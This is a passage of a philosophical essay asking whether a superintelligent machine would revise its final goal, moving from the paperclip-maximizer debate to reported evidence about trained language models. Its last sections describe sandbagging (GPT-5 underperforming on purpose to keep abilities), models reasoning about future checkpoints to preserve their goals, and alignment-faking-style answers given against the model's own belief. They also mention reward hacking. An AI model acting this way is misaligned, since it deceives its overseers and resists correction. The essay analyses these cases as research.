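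The argument allows exceptions, as with the mine owner who will deal with Clippy only if it makes keeping its commitments a final goal. In a more extreme example from Häggström, a more powerful machine kidnaps Clippy, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If Clippy refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If Clippy obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the mountain Kebnekaise. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so Clippy rewrites its goal.

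Häggström notes that this works on both classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not on functional decision theory, a newer one designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. If Clippy obeys, it has a new final end by the dependence test, since it will go on protecting ecosystems without caring what happens to the heap. Like Kate when she chose surgery, it adopts a new end for the sake of an older one and then pursues the new end for its own sake.

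### What the argument takes for granted

Williams thought people also change their ends in other ways. In *Internal and external reasons*, he says that deliberation can have "all sorts of effect on S", and he does not require people to ask first which changes would serve their present S best. A man who wants a new road may lose the desire once he pictures the traffic outside his window. He is thinking about the road, not about whether he would be better off without the desire. Similarly, Walter did not ask whether loving string quartets would serve his love of maps.

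The goal-stability argument shows that Clippy would not choose to stop wanting paperclips unless this led to more of them. It does not rule out a change that Clippy doesn't choose. Beliefs can change in this way. A juror might be certain that she would gain nothing by changing her mind about the defendant, and then change it after hearing a witness.

Defenders of the argument can reply that Clippy would foresee such changes and guard against them, as people sometimes do. A keen hunter may refuse to watch a film about deer because he suspects it would spoil his hunting. But the film threatens his hunting only because he already has some sympathy for animals. Clippy can safely watch any film, because its S contains nothing that a film could appeal to. It keeps its goal mainly because we described it as having no other motivations, and the goal-stability argument adds little to that description.

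The argument matters more for Magpie, which also cares a little about people but will not give up a single paperclip for them. If Magpie expects that dwelling on its neighbours' complaints would make it care more about the neighbours than about paperclips, it will stop. But Magpie can avoid the change only if it predicts it, and it may have to think about the complaints to find out whether thinking about them is risky.

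### Four ways to deny that a machine would reconsider

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who expect a highly intelligent machine to keep a foolish goal use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. But the orthogonality thesis, they argue, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

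Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. People who fear such machines expect it to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think beyond the board in this way would never realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They list four possible replies from someone who expects its thinking to stop there.

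1. The machine could not reflect on its goals.
2. It could reflect on them but would not.
3. It would reflect on them but never revise them.
4. It would revise them but not act on the revised goals.

One objection is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so a machine with more general intelligence than people should be able to do the same.

Häggström agrees that the machine could reflect on its goals, since a superintelligent machine can by definition do whatever people can. He rejects the idea that it might revise its goals but not act on them, because in the theory of artificial intelligence a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, which may depend on its design. But he thinks, based on the goal-stability argument, that it would rarely or never revise that goal, except in special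 cases like the kidnapping.

He also denies that it is arbitrary to expect the Go program to have some thoughts and not others. A reasoner may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence, for example, makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, he says, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is false for a machine to which "negative utility" means winning fewer games.

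That seems too quick, because Müller and Cannon were not asking what the words would mean to a machine that cared only about Go. Häggström has a better answer that doesn't redefine anything. Suppose the claim is that killing everyone would reduce total pleasure minus suffering. The program could recognize this as true and still not care, since its goal is to win at Go.

### Whether a goal that changes was ever final

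The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

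The same answer could be given about anyone. When Jane comes to love music, we could say that her final end was always to pursue whatever she came to love. Nobody would then ever change a final end, but only because we had redescribed every change. The description also doesn't help us predict anything. If only machines that will never adopt another goal count as paperclip maximizers, we could watch a machine make paperclips for ten years and still not know whether it is one.

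Häggström admits that his position would fail if three theses were all true: that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that these truths can be known, and that a strong form of moral judgement internalism holds. He doubts the combination, which he calls a tall order, but does not claim to have refuted it.

At Stuart Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the three theses are true. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, and where a machine ended up would then depend on where it started. Smith's example of Shinger and Shcanlon, two philosophers who reflected as well as anyone could and ended up with different desires, suggests something like this.

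### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung thinks Müller and Cannon have misunderstood what they need to refute. The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligent machine might not care about the answers to moral questions, even if it were better than anyone at finding them. Clippy, for example, could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to do what they recommend.

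Müller and Cannon doubt that moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and say that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it. Dung argues that only what serves a machine's present goals can motivate it. This is similar to Sinhababu's principle that reasoning produces a new desire only from an old one, but it is stricter. Sinhababu's principle allows Kate to love surgery for its own sake, and he applies it only to human beings.

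Dung also considers Häggström's three theses, and uses the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show that two of them have a good deal of support. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what morality is, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were more divided on internalism, with 41.18% accepting or leaning towards it and 44.80% favoring its denial. The survey had no question on whether moral truths can be known.

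We can't multiply these percentages to find how many specialists accept both views because, as Dung points out, moral realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share who favor both could be anywhere from about 7% to about 41%. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can defeat the motivation, and neither view guarantees that Clippy would stop.

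Dung grants the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument and still thinks it gives no protection. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it. Internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but say that he does not sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong, and perhaps uses the word "wrong" only as other people use it. Similarly, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalists would add only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement.

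This reply does not show that Häggström's three theses could all be true while Clippy carried on. If Clippy cannot sincerely judge that killing is wrong, it does not know that killing is wrong, so intelligence was not enough for it to learn the moral truth. In effect, Dung keeps internalism and gives up the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn moral truths. Kantians would resist this, because they think that anyone who reasons well enough will be motivated to act morally. Other internalists have little reason to expect a more intelligent machine to be more likely to make sincere moral judgments.

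### Why people revise their ends

Anyone who predicts that Clippy will keep its goal should be able to explain why people often do not keep theirs. One of Dung's explanations is that people's final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise either. But hunger strikers give up food for a cause, and Kate went on loving her husband after he could no longer do anything for her. If we don't count her love or their cause as a final end, we can still claim that final ends are stable, but the claim no longer covers most of what people care about.

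Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they have no clear view of what they ultimately want. They try one thing after another until something suits them, and other people can easily influence them. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would know what it wanted. The closest human comparison he offers is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

Confusion explains some changes, such as a man's drift from one enthusiasm to the next, but not Miriam's. She understood her father and herself better after she had reconsidered what a good daughter does. Totschnig accepts that people have messy minds, but he thinks they sometimes change direction because they have reached a different view of where value comes from.

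Dung's other explanation is more plausible. He argues that in many current systems, the process that sets the final goal is independent of the system's reasoning, while in people the two may be mixed. If so, whether reflection can change a machine's goal depends partly on the machine's design.

### Finding out what the goal means

Totschnig's own objection is that a machine has to understand its goal in terms of what it believes about the world, so the goal's meaning may change as the machine learns. Technical definitions don't prevent this, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, someone whose instructions mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released, would have to decide whether to drop the instructions or guess what their author would have wanted.

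Even Clippy's definition of a paperclip, which requires that the object can hold ten sheets of paper, leaves some cases unclear. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether an object still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because Clippy has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. If it doesn't, Clippy will have to leave some paper in the world, and perhaps some people. This could greatly change what Clippy does, but Clippy would only have worked out its old end in more detail, so on the content test it has gained no new one.

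Totschnig also claims that a machine with general intelligence would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would drop a goal without such support. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it seems weaker than the one about meaning. Clippy can know that people expect goals to have a justification without seeking one for its own goal. The argument would apply to a machine that already wanted its goals to be justified. Such a machine might not settle on goals we would like, and Totschnig concludes that we should neither fear a paperclip maximizer nor hope for an obedient servant.

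Petersen argues that working out a vague goal could lead a machine to ethics. He starts from a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. He responds with Richardson's idea that we can make a vague end more specific by making it cohere with everything else we think and want. On this view, coherence is enough of a standard to guide the change, but too formal to be a goal itself.

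His argument continues roughly as follows.

1. A machine needs its goals to fit together over time, so it must treat its future selves as partners in one project.
2. Engineers can copy and alter software, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future self and a separate descendant with the same goal.
3. The machine will see that it stands to its designers much as its descendants stand to it, so their purposes bear on what its own goal means.
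4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's, so the machine must try to make everyone's goals cohere, and doing that is ethical reasoning.

Petersen supports the opening step with Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, like Parfit's imagined man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. He thinks she is hardly a single agent.

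The argument is weakest where it moves from descendants to designers. Clippy has a good reason to cooperate with its descendants, because they will make paperclips. It may learn from its designers' purposes what they meant by "paperclip", but it will consult those purposes only if its goal is to make whatever they meant. Smith's argument about ideal agents has a similar gap, since a person's grounds for protecting his own future self do not extend to strangers. Petersen put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, and he conceded that a machine with a simple, precisely specified goal might escape his argument. In a footnote to *Machines learning values* (2020), he described the comfort his earlier paper offered as "pretty cold".

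### Whether learning to cooperate teaches concern

Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it may leave out the possibility that a mind could not become very intelligent without acquiring some concern for others. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, explores the idea that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations have a common root. If they do, removing the ethical part of a mind might seriously damage the rest.

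Railton finds suggestive evidence in research showing that psychopaths, often imagined as cold and rational, have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and anticipating bad outcomes, even for themselves. Other manipulative people can be clever and successful, but he points out that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from helping to sustain one. Driverless cars would learn faster by pooling their data than by each using its own to gain an advantage over the others.

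Dung replies that Railton, too, confuses abilities with motives. This is not quite fair, since Railton asks about a capacity to *respond* appropriately to ethical considerations, not just to recognize them. Still, the evidence is inconclusive, as the example of the driverless cars shows. Clippy would share its data for as long as doing so led to more paperclips, so by the dependence test its cooperation would be a means. To show that Clippy would change its final goal, Railton would need evidence that learning to cooperate makes a mind care about others for their own sake. People who grow up among other people often come to care in this way, but a machine may learn very differently. Railton offers the connection as a possibility and does not claim that every intelligent machine must be ethical.

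### What trained systems show

Nobody writes a final goal into a language model the way we wrote one into Clippy. Developers first train the model to predict text and then reward some of its answers, which makes similar answers more likely. According to Dung, the reward function seems to determine the final goal of a system trained by reward, at least if we understand goals as patterns in behavior. He mentions game-playing programs that go in circles forever because this collects points.

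But a reward need not become what the learner wants. Petersen notes that evolution rewards people for eating, having sex and looking after their young, and that these rewards lead enough of them to reproduce. It does not follow that reproduction is their one final goal. Similarly, a machine rewarded for seeing paperclips might come to want paperclips, or only the sight of them. If it wanted only the sight, it could tape a photograph of paperclips over its camera.

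If training leaves a system with many ends and no fixed ranking, the goal-stability argument has no single criterion to start from. Petersen gives the example of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between Columbia and Harvard. In Petersen's invented figures, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If Raiffa weights them 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If he weights them 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Such a person can change what he pursues by reflecting on the weights, though not always for the better. For example, he may decide that he never wanted something because he can't get it, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing".

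The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes take their own training into account, acting partly on the basis of how their behavior will affect future checkpoints (later saved versions of the model). In some cases they describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. A model that did this to preserve its present goals would be reasoning much as the goal-stability argument predicts, but we would still need to know whether it was protecting those goals for their own sake or only because it thought its developers wanted them.

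The motive behind such a choice can be unclear. Suppose a model in training must choose between the answer it believes is right and the answer it thinks the training expects. It reasons that training will not make it less honest if it gives the expected answer, so it gives that answer.

If the model means what it writes, it is prepared to give an answer it does not believe so that it can remain honest later, much as Clippy might accept fewer paperclips today to make more later. But the model also thinks the expected answer will earn a reward, so it might give that answer without caring about its future honesty. Written reasoning can be hard to interpret even on simpler points. OpenAI found that a model's reasoning about its tests had become so elaborate in some cases by the end of one stage of reward training that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

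Other findings concern ends that people give to models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to keep abilities it could use for a long-term goal. Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, also found that goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), such as "Your only goal is X", significantly influenced how deceptive GPT-5 was. A model can evidently reason from such an end for the length of a task, but this does not show that it would keep the end once the instruction was gone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that unwanted actions making up fewer than 0.01% of the cases in its monitoring were attempts to finish the user's task and did not serve any independent goal.

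Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation has some further support. The post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also distinguishes between being able to explain what an action would lead to and being influenced by that knowledge when acting. It takes recent incidents as some evidence that a model can have the knowledge without being influenced by it. But the post is about consequences in general, and a model that overlooks them in the middle of a long task may be more like a distracted person than an amoralist.

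None of these observations shows a model reaching a new final end by reflection. When a model reasons about future checkpoints, it is considering changes that training would make, which are more like an upbringing than like deliberation. A closer test would let a model with a settled end think, argue and try things out, without rewarding any conclusion. If the model came to pursue something new, researchers could remove its original end and see whether it kept pursuing the new one.
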